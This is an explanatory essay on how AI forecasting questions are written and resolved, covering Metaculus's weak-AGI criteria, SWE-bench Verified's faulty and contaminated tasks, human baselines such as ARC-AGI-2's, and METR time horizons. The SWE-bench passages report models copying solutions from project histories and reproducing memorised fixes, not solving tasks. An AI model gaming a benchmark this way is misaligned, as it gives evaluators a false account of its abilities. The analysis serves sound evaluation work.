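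Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), shows how much the interpretation of the silver-medal test matters. In October 2025 its median was May 10, 2029, almost nineteen months after the median for weakly general AI at the time. Both medians can be right if the silver-medal test is much easier than the adversarial one. Anyone who thinks it is just as hard should have expected weakly general AI no earlier than 2029, whatever they believed about the other three conditions.

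AI met the Winograd and SAT conditions much sooner. In February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted only the Atari game as outstanding, Blockchain News reported. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* says he credited GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd condition and GPT-4 with meeting the SAT one. GPT-3 seems too early, since OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model reported a score of 77.7% on WinoGrande. Still, it would be surprising if today's best models couldn't reach 90%, and a model that can solve FrontierMath's hardest problems won't struggle with the SAT's school algebra.

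The SAT condition in *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. A training set drawn from much of the internet probably contains far more than that, and outsiders can't count them. Metaculus later dropped the limit, which made the condition easier to check but made a high score weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning. People who forecast before the change were also answering a slightly different question from those who forecast after it.

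### How an old Atari game came to matter so much

In *Montezuma's Revenge* (1984), the player collects keys, opens doors and avoids traps in an underground pyramid. Rewards are so rare that a program learning by trial and error can play for a long time without finding out what to do. The weakly general AI criteria link to an earlier Metaculus question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), whose forecasters settled on June 2019.

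Specialised programs can now explore the whole first level, but slowly. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares a new search method with an older one called Go-Explore. The new method reached the last of the 24 rooms in 60% of runs, and those runs took a median of 43 million frames. Go-Explore reached it in 62% of runs, with a median of 42 million. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so the limit of 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. If the paper counts frames of the game itself, both methods typically needed just under 200 hours, nearly twice the limit. Halving the time still wouldn't settle the question, because neither program can hold a conversation or sit an exam.

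A general-purpose model could also play the game very well and still fail. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that a player can finish the first level after visiting only 15 rooms, so somebody would have to deliberately send the model into the other nine. The wording also doesn't specify whether the model must visit all 24 rooms in one game or can do so over many games, or whether it may have read a walkthrough beforehand.

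Counting rooms does avoid one problem with counting points. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug in the game's middle room that lets a player use a key, collect a reward, pick up the key again when it reappears, and repeat this forever. A program could pass any points threshold this way without reaching any new rooms.

The greater difficulty is that few people are trying to beat the record. Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the highest published score on Montezuma's Revenge by a learning program without special knowledge of the game, first for January 2022 and then for February 2023. *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median forecast of about 81,000 for the earlier date, and *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) had a median of 1.08 million for the later one. The answer both times was about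 43,800, even though AI improved enormously over that year.

So the date now depends a lot on something trivial, namely whether a leading company ever has a reason to test its system on *Montezuma's Revenge* and report the rooms it reached. The criteria partly address this by also accepting a confident and credible statement from a system's developers that it could meet the conditions, but a company gains little by making one about a forty-year-old game. One trader on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* explicitly cited the game and the single-system rule as reasons for betting no.

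The forecasts moved as you would expect if leftovers like these had become the obstacle. According to the technology site The Decoder, the median forecast for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that was January 2026. Metaculus still showed 2026 in February 2025, but its median was October 17, 2027 by the end of that October and June 23, 2028 in June 2026.

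Part of this drift is automatic. When a date passes without the event, forecasters have to move the probability they had put on it to later dates. But between October 2025 and June 2026, the median for Metaculus's harder question, about "general" AI, moved four months earlier, from June to February 2033, while the median for the weaker milestone moved eight months later. Forecasters had probably begun to doubt that anyone would complete the weaker milestone's last requirements, since they had evidently not lost confidence in AI itself.

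In late October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030 for general AI. The lower quartile for weakly general AI was September 23, 2026, so the community gave a 25% chance that it had already arrived by then. The rules allow a date in the past because they backdate the answer to the day when somebody first publicly described the successful system. More AI progress can't resolve the uncertainty about whether weakly general AI was already here.

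### Requiring several things at once

A conjunctive question resolves yes only if every condition holds. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of meeting each of four conditions by the end of 2030. The chance of meeting all four is 41% (0.8⁴) if the conditions are independent, and 80% if AI always meets either all of them or none.

If four conditions each have an 80% chance, the chance of all four is 41% if they are independent and 80% if they always occur together. AI abilities tend to improve together, so the true figure is usually in between. Suppose there is a 60% chance of fast progress, in which case each condition has a 95% chance, and a 40% chance of slow progress, in which case each has a 57.5% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, and the chance of all four is 0.6 × 0.95⁴ + 0.4 × 0.575⁴, or about 53%.

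Requiring several conditions also pushes back the median date. Suppose each of four conditions has a median date of 2030, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of three years. Each then has an 84% chance of having happened by 2033. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four have happened by then is 0.84⁴, or about 50%, so the median date for all four together is about 2033, three years later than for each alone.

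When one condition is much less likely to be met than the others, the forecast depends mostly on that one. For example, if three conditions each have a 95% chance and the fourth has a 40% chance, the chance of meeting all four is 34% when they are independent, and it can't exceed 40% however strongly they are correlated. Making the three likely conditions certain would raise the forecast from 34% to 40%, while doubling the chance of the unlikely one would raise it to 69%. A writer who adds a condition for completeness should therefore consider what would happen if it were the only one still unmet.

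Metaculus's general AI question has the same structure with harder parts, including a long adversarial Turing test, high scores on a broad set of exam questions, and the assembly of a complicated model car from its instructions. In February 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded a median forecast of April 2033 for this question. Because of the model car, the milestone depends on physical skill, as HLMI does.

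A writer can make a question with several conditions less strict by requiring most of them instead of all. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and, as AGI Society reports, would treat success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. If ten tasks are independent and a system has an 80% chance of passing each, it has an 11% chance of passing all ten and a 68% chance of passing at least eight. Requiring only eight also prevents any single task from delaying a "yes" resolution for years. The drawback is that a system may pass while completely lacking an ability the writer cared about.

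Partial credit is another option. According to Lee, the State of AI Report grades a prediction with several parts on every part, not just the easiest. It marked two of the ten predictions in its previous edition as hits, three as misses and five as partials. Yes/no and date questions have no middle grade, so their writers have to decide in advance whether a near miss counts.

The single-system rule works like a further condition. In September 2026, leading figures in the industry declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Within days, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it, so AGI Society didn't count the discovery as something Astra can do. A question should state whether different models from one company may share the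 work, since companies increasingly sell them as one product. It should also state whether a developer may train a model specifically to meet the conditions. One model trained on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge* would be unified in Metaculus's sense without being general in any interesting sense.

### Composite scores

A composite score avoids the stubborn-condition problem by combining many results into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in 2025, draws on dozens of benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

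1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The leading model in mid-December 2025 was at 154.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 170 should score 88%, one at 190 should score 98%, and one at 210 should score 99.8%. The first 20-point gain in capability adds ten percentage points to the score, and the second adds fewer than two. Once models saturate this benchmark, it adds almost no information about which is more capable, and the index depends on harder benchmarks to distinguish them. A neglected test can't hold the index back the way *Montezuma's Revenge* can delay the resolution of Metaculus's question.

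The index avoids a ceiling only as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests, though. Adding tests also requires refitting the curves, which can change old models' scores. A threshold of, say, 170 has no obvious meaning, so you would have to look up which models and tests are near it before you could say what a forecast implies for jobs or safety. The index seems best suited to questions about the speed of progress, such as how many points the top score will rise in a year.

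*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, makes a more direct comparison with humans. It divides the mental abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, such as reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. AGI corresponds to 100%, so although the score is an average, reaching the milestone again requires meeting every condition, in this case full marks in all ten areas. Lowering the threshold to 90% would remove that requirement, but a system could then qualify with full marks in nine areas and no ability to remember anything new.

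The benchmarks in a composite index can also change while a question is open. Metaculus asked for the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on August 31, 2026. Artificial Analysis, which publishes the index, had dropped a major coding benchmark from its rankings by early July. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored histories instead of solving the tasks.

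### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified shows how a careful benchmark can lose its value within two years. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaner version of SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 of the original tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

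The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) were faulty, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

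The most common fault was that the tests required a detail that the task never mentioned. For one bug in the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the task description, so a correct solution fails if it calls the function anything else. Other tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests checked fixes for three.

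The other problem was contamination, meaning that models had seen the test material during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number. Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse, because a model that can reproduce the original fix can also supply the unmentioned details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one, its reasoning included a parameter name learned from a later release of the software.

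Suppose somebody had asked in 2025 whether any model would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. That score requires solving 450 tasks, but only 418 are free of the faults that OpenAI found. A model would therefore have to pass at least 32 tasks whose tests tend to reject correct work, and the easiest way to do that is to memorize the answers. Above about 84%, a higher score might reflect a model's training data more than its programming ability.

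OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but retracted the recommendation less than five months later. Top scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8, 2026.

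The top score at the time, 80.3%, meant little because many of the tasks were broken. That score represented 587 solved tasks. OpenAI's AI-assisted review judged 200 tasks to be broken and left 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the successes were on broken tasks. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. Some broken tasks favoured the model because their tests were so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Faulty tests can therefore raise or lower a score, and a forecaster can't correct for them by adding a fixed allowance.

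OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and reviewers grade as a whole. This should reduce contamination, but it makes a forecast depend more on the tasks' owner. If the owner stops running the test, outsiders can't run it instead.

### What to write into the question

A question like "Will an AI score 85% on SWE-bench Verified?" leaves out most of what determines the score. Developers have not all used the same tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks didn't run properly on their computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version with 484. Omitting 16 tasks probably makes little difference, but in the extreme case, where a model solves all 484 and none of the other 16, it raises the score by 3.2 percentage points, which is enough to decide a question with a close threshold.

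The harness can matter far more. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits (how much text a model may read and write), and scores rose significantly for the unchanged models it retested. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The number of attempts has a similar effect. A model that solves each task half the time scores 50% with one attempt, but about 94% if a task counts as solved when any of four independent attempts succeeds.

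The question also needs to specify whose published scores count. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, notes that SWE-bench's official leaderboard rarely changes, and welcomes a full update because AI companies had not produced the results themselves. A question that relies on a slow leaderboard may resolve "no" because nobody added the newest model. One that accepts companies' own figures will resolve sooner, but lets each company choose the test conditions.

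For an invented benchmark called RepairBench, the criteria might read like this:

> This question resolves yes if, before January 1, 2029 (UTC), any AI system scores at least 85% across all 400 tasks of RepairBench version 2.1. Only results that the benchmark's maintainers or Epoch AI publish will count. The system must use the maintainers' standard harness, version 3, with one attempt per task, no internet access, and at most $20 of computing per task at public prices. Corrections to faulty tasks count only if the maintainers publish them before the qualifying result.

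These criteria still don't cover the benchmark's retirement. Cancelling the question in that case can distort the forecast, even though it seems fair. A forecaster might see a 60% chance of fast progress, in which an AI passes 85% and the maintainers then retire the benchmark, and a 40% chance of slow progress, in which no AI passes and the benchmark survives. If retirement cancels the question, it is scored only in the slow case, where it resolves No. The forecaster's best report is then the lowest probability the site accepts, even though they believe an AI has a 60% chance of passing.

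Switching automatically to the successor isn't much better, because a threshold set for the old benchmark doesn't fit the new one. The first top score on SWE-bench Pro was 23.3%, when the best models already solved about three quarters of SWE-bench Verified, so switching would have made an 85% threshold far harder to reach.

A better rule is that a qualifying score counts from the day it is published, whatever happens to the benchmark afterwards. If the maintainers abandon the benchmark before any system qualifies, a named organisation can run the leading models on a stored copy of the tasks shortly before the deadline. The question writer should secure that organisation's agreement and the funding before the question opens. The writer should also decide what happens if an audit finds that models have memorised the answers. One option is to require the same score on new tasks that the organisation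 has kept private, which would have caught much of what went wrong with SWE-bench Verified.

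## Deciding which humans to compare with, and under what conditions

To find out whether an AI that scores 68% on a benchmark is as good as people at the tasks, somebody has to test people too. The result depends on whom they test and how they combine many people's scores into one number. "Human-level" could refer to novices, typical adults, working professionals or top experts, and in chess a question writer could even require the highest rating anyone has ever reached.

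Suppose ten tax accountants answer the same 100 questions about tax returns without software. They score 38, 43, 48, 53, 58, 62, 66, 70, 77 and 85. An AI scores 68 on the same questions.

| Human comparison | Score | Does the AI pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Median of ten adults with no training in tax | 30 | Yes |
| Median of the ten accountants | 60 | Yes |
| 90th percentile of the accountants | 78 | No |
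| Best accountant | 85 | No |
| Questions that at least two accountants answered correctly | 91 | No |
| Questions that at least one accountant answered correctly | 97 | No |
| Median of the accountants when they use tax software | 74 | No |

The score of 97 is a pooled best, which counts a question as solved if any of the ten accountants solved it. No individual accountant scored 97. The pooled score assumes that someone can always tell which accountant is right, but a real team that disagreed would sometimes pick a wrong answer. It also gives the humans ten attempts at each question. A fairer comparison would also give the AI ten attempts and count a question as solved if any of them succeeded.

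The median is a reasonable baseline for judging whether an AI could do a typical accountant's work. The 90th percentile, which LEAP uses in its definition of AGI, is closer to what a client with a difficult case would look for. The pooled best is useful for finding out whether some people can still do anything the AI can't. HLMI's wording leaves this choice open, because "human workers" could mean typical workers or the best worker at each task.

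### Tools, time, pay and the year

In the table, the same accountants have a median score of 60 without software and 74 with it, so the AI beats the first median but not the second. Banning software makes sense if you want to know how much accountants know from memory. For a forecast about jobs, they should have the tools they normally use at work and a realistic amount of time. Time matters even more for measures such as METR's, which use human working time as the unit.

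People who receive a flat fee have little reason to persist with a difficult question. Paying them for each correct answer gives them a reason to persist, but in a fixed-length session it also gives them a reason to skip the questions that take longest.

The year from which the human professionals are drawn matters because people increasingly work with AI. If a question for 2030 lets accountants use the AI of 2030, their baseline will rise whenever AI improves. An AI working alone might never beat a person who can run the same AI and correct its mistakes. If the question bans AI, it may compare the system with accountants working in a way that few still do. LEAP keeps the baseline fixed by specifying professionals of 2025, but a resolver in 2040 can't go back and test them, so somebody needs to collect data on their performance now.

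Testers can also measure people both with and without AI. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases on their own, then reassessed the same cases on the same day with an AI's suggestions. This design gives a question writer two baselines from one group of doctors. But a second look at a case might help even without the AI. Giving a random half of the doctors a second look without suggestions would measure that effect.

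### Why ARC-AGI-2 has human scores of 100% and 53%

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The foundation lists humans at 100% on its leaderboard. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the figure should be about 53%.

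The 100% is a pooled score. For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it, or at least one part of it, within two attempts. This filter guaranteed a human score of 100% by the same measure, though no individual had to solve every puzzle. On average, each person attempted about 33 of the 1,848 test grids in the original pool.

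The 53% is an estimate of the average person's success rate on the 120 puzzles that the foundation uses to rank commercial AI systems. The post's author read from a chart in the technical report that about 4.8 people on average had solved each puzzle. The foundation said in its launch announcement that about nine or ten people had attempted each one. Dividing 4.8 by 9 gives 53%, and dividing by 10 gives 48%.

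Both numbers can describe the same performance. If nine people each have an independent 53% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.47⁹ − 9 × 0.53 × 0.47⁸ ≈ 98.8%.

The 53% comes only from puzzles that had passed the selection, though. The post's author also read from the chart that more than 300 of the puzzles tested were each solved by fewer than two people. If the team had kept every puzzle, the pooled score would therefore have been well below 100%. Even so, the selection rule lets in some puzzles that most people can't do. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is a 26% chance that two or more of nine testers will.

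Chollet and colleagues adopted their rule to make sure that people without special training could solve every puzzle. The foundation wants tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and an AI's failure on a puzzle is more informative if ordinary people have solved it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the next version of the benchmark, likewise gives "100% solvability" as the goal of the human testing. Chollet's team also wanted its own data on human performance, collected under consistent conditions, because the original ARC-AGI had no such baseline for its hidden puzzles.

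But the 100% means that people can solve the puzzles, while an AI's score on the same leaderboard is the share of puzzles that one system solved. Someone who reads down the column will naturally take the 100% for one person's score, especially since the 98% listed for the original ARC-AGI was the score of one person who attempted all 100 hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new puzzles take people about ten times as long as the original ones, roughly 300 seconds instead of 30, but a reader who compares the two percentages could conclude that the new puzzles are slightly easier for people.

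The 53% isn't exact either. According to the technical report, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. If an average of seven people, rather than nine, attempted each of the 120 ranking puzzles, the success rate would be 69%. Chollet and colleagues give overall success rates of 75% by puzzle and 66% by test grid, though the post's author thinks easier training puzzles raised these averages. The foundation has since published its human test data, so anybody can check how many people attempted each puzzle.

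The test conditions probably lowered the human average of 53%. Participants received $115–150 for the session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, which gave them a reason to skip slow puzzles. For example, a two-minute puzzle with an 80% chance of success earns an expected $2 a minute, while a ten-minute puzzle with a 50% chance earns 25 cents a minute. The team counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so most skipped puzzles would have counted as failures. With more time and no reason to hurry, the same people might have solved considerably more.

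The answer to a question like "When will AI beat humans on ARC-AGI-2?" depends largely on which of these baselines is used. The post's author considered the human average surpassed once OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 52.9% and a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher. If the baseline is 100%, no AI can beat it, because a perfect score only ties. A system that scores in the mid-nineties, as Metaculus forecasters expected for 2026, solves far more puzzles than the average participant did, but a resolver who relies on the leaderboard's human entry would still have to rate it below human level.

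### What Microsoft's diagnosis study supports

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of its medical system MAI-DxO, which asks questions about a simulated patient, orders tests, and then commits to a diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with them, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians scored 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

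The AI's advantage depends heavily on which physicians it is compared with and on which cases. On the hard cases, it was nearly four times as accurate as physicians without references and 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with references. On the emergency cases, it was 1.7 times as accurate as physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes it as "more than twice as accurate as general physicians", which is fair for the hard cases as long as readers notice the word "general". The title of Microsoft's own announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), is much broader.

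An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail about the humans. The researchers recruited 21 doctors from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They worked alone through a text chat, in which a language model supplied findings from the case file on request. Another language model judged whether their diagnoses were right. The researchers prohibited AI, and also search engines because the cases were online. The doctors were right 19.9% of the time on average, and the best was right 41% of the time.

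These doctors had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. In a hospital, a generalist with a case this strange would consult colleagues and probably refer the patient to a specialist. The AI did have a simulated panel, in which one language model played five doctors with different roles, such as proposing diagnoses and challenging them. The most accurate version combined the answers of several panels. The panels explain little of the gap, though, because OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without one.

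Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team. The 2026 study again used individual physicians, so it supports claims about how AI compares with individual doctors much better than claims about how it compares with hospital teams.

| Claim | Does the study support it? |
|---|---|
| On these simulated cases, MAI-DxO finds the diagnosis more often than a generalist working alone | Yes, even when the generalist can use textbooks and online references on the hard cases |
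| It outperforms specialists in their own fields | No, because the physicians were generalists |
| It outperforms a hospital team | No, because the physicians worked individually |
| It outperforms doctors who use AI | No, because that needs a group of doctors with AI |
| Patients would do better with it | No, because the cases were simulations with no treatment or outcomes |

Nori and colleagues also point out that none of the patients in the hard cases was healthy, so they could not measure how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person. A system that always suspected a rare disease might do well on these cases but raise too many false alarms in an ordinary clinic. The emergency cases are therefore better evidence about everyday medicine, and the AI still led by 33 points on those.

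*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* goes further and calls studies that compare AI with physicians in text-only simulations scientifically invalid, because working from text handicaps the doctors. Physicians do lose a lot when they can't see or touch a patient. But Microsoft's design partly addresses this criticism, since the doctors chose their own questions and tests instead of reading a finished summary. The result also seems valid as a finding about diagnosis through text, though using it to resolve a question about clinical practice in general would be a mistake.

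The AI's lead was smaller on other emergency cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. A question that required an AI to beat emergency physicians by 20 percentage points would resolve yes on Microsoft's study and no on this one, so the writer needs to specify the cases as well as the profession.

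### How much ten people can show

Even with the right humans and conditions, a small group can mislead, because ten other accountants would have produced a different average. The ten in the earlier example averaged 60, with a standard deviation of 15, so the standard error of their average is 15 / √10, or about 4.7. For ten people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction, which is about 11 points here. The average for accountants in general could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 71.

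The AI's score of 68 falls inside that interval. The AI beat the average of these ten people, but the test doesn't show that it is better than the average accountant. The test also doesn't show that they are equally good, since the data would also fit an average of 50 for all accountants.

With the same average and standard deviation, 16 accountants would be just enough to put 68 outside the interval. Someone planning a test should recruit more, because the next sample may have a different average or standard deviation. If the AI's true lead is eight points, a test needs about 30 accountants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

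The AI's score also has sampling error. If the 100 questions are a random sample of the tax questions accountants encounter, a score of 68% has a margin of error of about nine points. Asking more questions reduces that margin, but recruiting more accountants doesn't. If the forecasting question is only about these 100 questions, the margin doesn't matter.

High percentiles are harder to estimate than averages. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten people in a random sample fall below the true 90th percentile of their profession. A sample needs 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the top tenth. With only ten people, the estimate also depends on the formula used. For the ten accountants, a common spreadsheet formula gives a 90th percentile of 78, while another standard formula gives 84.

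"Better than the best human tested" is a poor standard because it rises with the number of people tested. If accountants' test scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of ten accountants will score about 83 on average, and the best of 100 about 98. An AI that scores 90 would usually beat the best person in the smaller group and lose to the best in the larger one. A question writer who wants a standard this high should name a fixed percentile or a particular record.

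In the 2025 version of Microsoft's study, 21 generalist doctors averaged about 20%, and none scored above 41%. Given those scores, the 95% interval for the doctors' average can't be much wider than plus or minus 10 points. The AI scored about 60 points above that average, so sampling error isn't the main worry. Recruiting 1,000 more generalists would have made the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't have shown how specialists would score.

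### Recording the baseline before the question opens

Published baselines often lack the details a resolver would need. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. If a forecasting question refers to "human performance" on a benchmark from one of the other 52 reports, the resolver will have no number to use.

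Researchers have begun to write checklists for this. Wei and colleagues published a review of human baselines with a checklist in 2025. The same year, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) set out a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, with a section on human comparisons. It asks for:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them
- the human performance statistics, and any differences between the human test and the AI test
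- the test conditions, including the resources that participants could use
- a reason for the choice of statistic, if it is neither the average nor the same measure as the AI's
- if there is no human baseline, an explanation and some other point of reference

The item about the choice of statistic would have helped with ARC-AGI-2. The benchmark's 100% human score is neither an average nor the measure used for AI, so this standard would have required the foundation to explain the figure beside the result. A forecasting question also needs to specify the year of the human test, the participants' pay and whether they may use AI.

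The safest method is to test the people first and write their score into the question as a number. For the accountants, the criteria might read like this:

> The human baseline is 61.4%, the mean score of 40 randomly selected licensed accountants who took the test in March 2027. They had four hours and their usual tax software, but no generative AI, and received $400 plus $5 for each correct answer. This question resolves yes if an AI system scores at least 66.4% on the same questions, with the same time limit and software, before January 1, 2030 (UTC).

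The five-point margin prevents a trivial lead from counting. Because the baseline is already a number, nobody has to recruit accountants in 2029 or argue about which ones are typical. Forecasters can see how demanding the threshold is before they answer. If the 40 accountants were unusually weak, the question can still be resolved, but a yes will be weaker evidence that AI outperforms accountants in general.

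## Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can do

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that an AI solves, which can't rise above 100%. METR avoids this ceiling by using human working time as its scale. It times skilled people on a wide range of tasks, then estimates the AI's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the AI fails half the time.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

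*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* uses 228. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. Professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, do each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if it has no reliable times.
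2. The AI attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the shorter time at which it crosses 80%.

The curve that METR fits is a logistic one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The fit supplies two numbers for each AI, the 50% horizon h and a slope β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

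t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (960 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes (186 minutes). If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, then 4^(1/β) = 960/186 = 5.16, and β = ln 4 / ln 5.16, or about 0.84. The formula then gives these chances of success:

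| Human time for the task | Mythos Preview's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |

A question about when AI will reach "an eight-hour time horizon" would resolve yes for this model at a 50% success rate and no at 80%. The chosen success rate can also change which AI is ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But Opus 4.5 had a flatter curve of success rate against task length, so at 80% the two were almost level, at about half an hour each.

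The figures at both ends of the table are not very reliable. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the 40-hour figure is an extrapolation. At the other end, one of the method's developers at METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of those tasks were broken, no AI could complete 99% of them, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

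The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, though people often take it for the time an AI can work on its own. AIs are usually several times faster when they succeed. The people are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code might need much less time. The figures apply mainly to software. When METR used the same method on tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

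### Why forecasters adopted it

Nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AIs in 2035, because nobody has built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* says time horizons were meant to solve this problem. They let METR put GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as models that write complex programs. Readers can also understand a measure in hours without having seen the tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

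Horizons kept growing exponentially while scores on other benchmarks reached their maximum, which also made the graph look easy to extend. But the forecast depends on which year the trend line starts from. METR found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. A horizon of five hours at the beginning of 2026 would grow to 18 hours in a year at the slowest of these rates and to 87 hours at the fastest.

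LEAP's panelists seem to have used something like the slow rate. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar medians for superforecasters (3.5 hours) and the public (3 hours). METR published Mythos Preview's result on May 8, more than seven months before the end of the forecast period, and it was already above the public's median and just below the other two.

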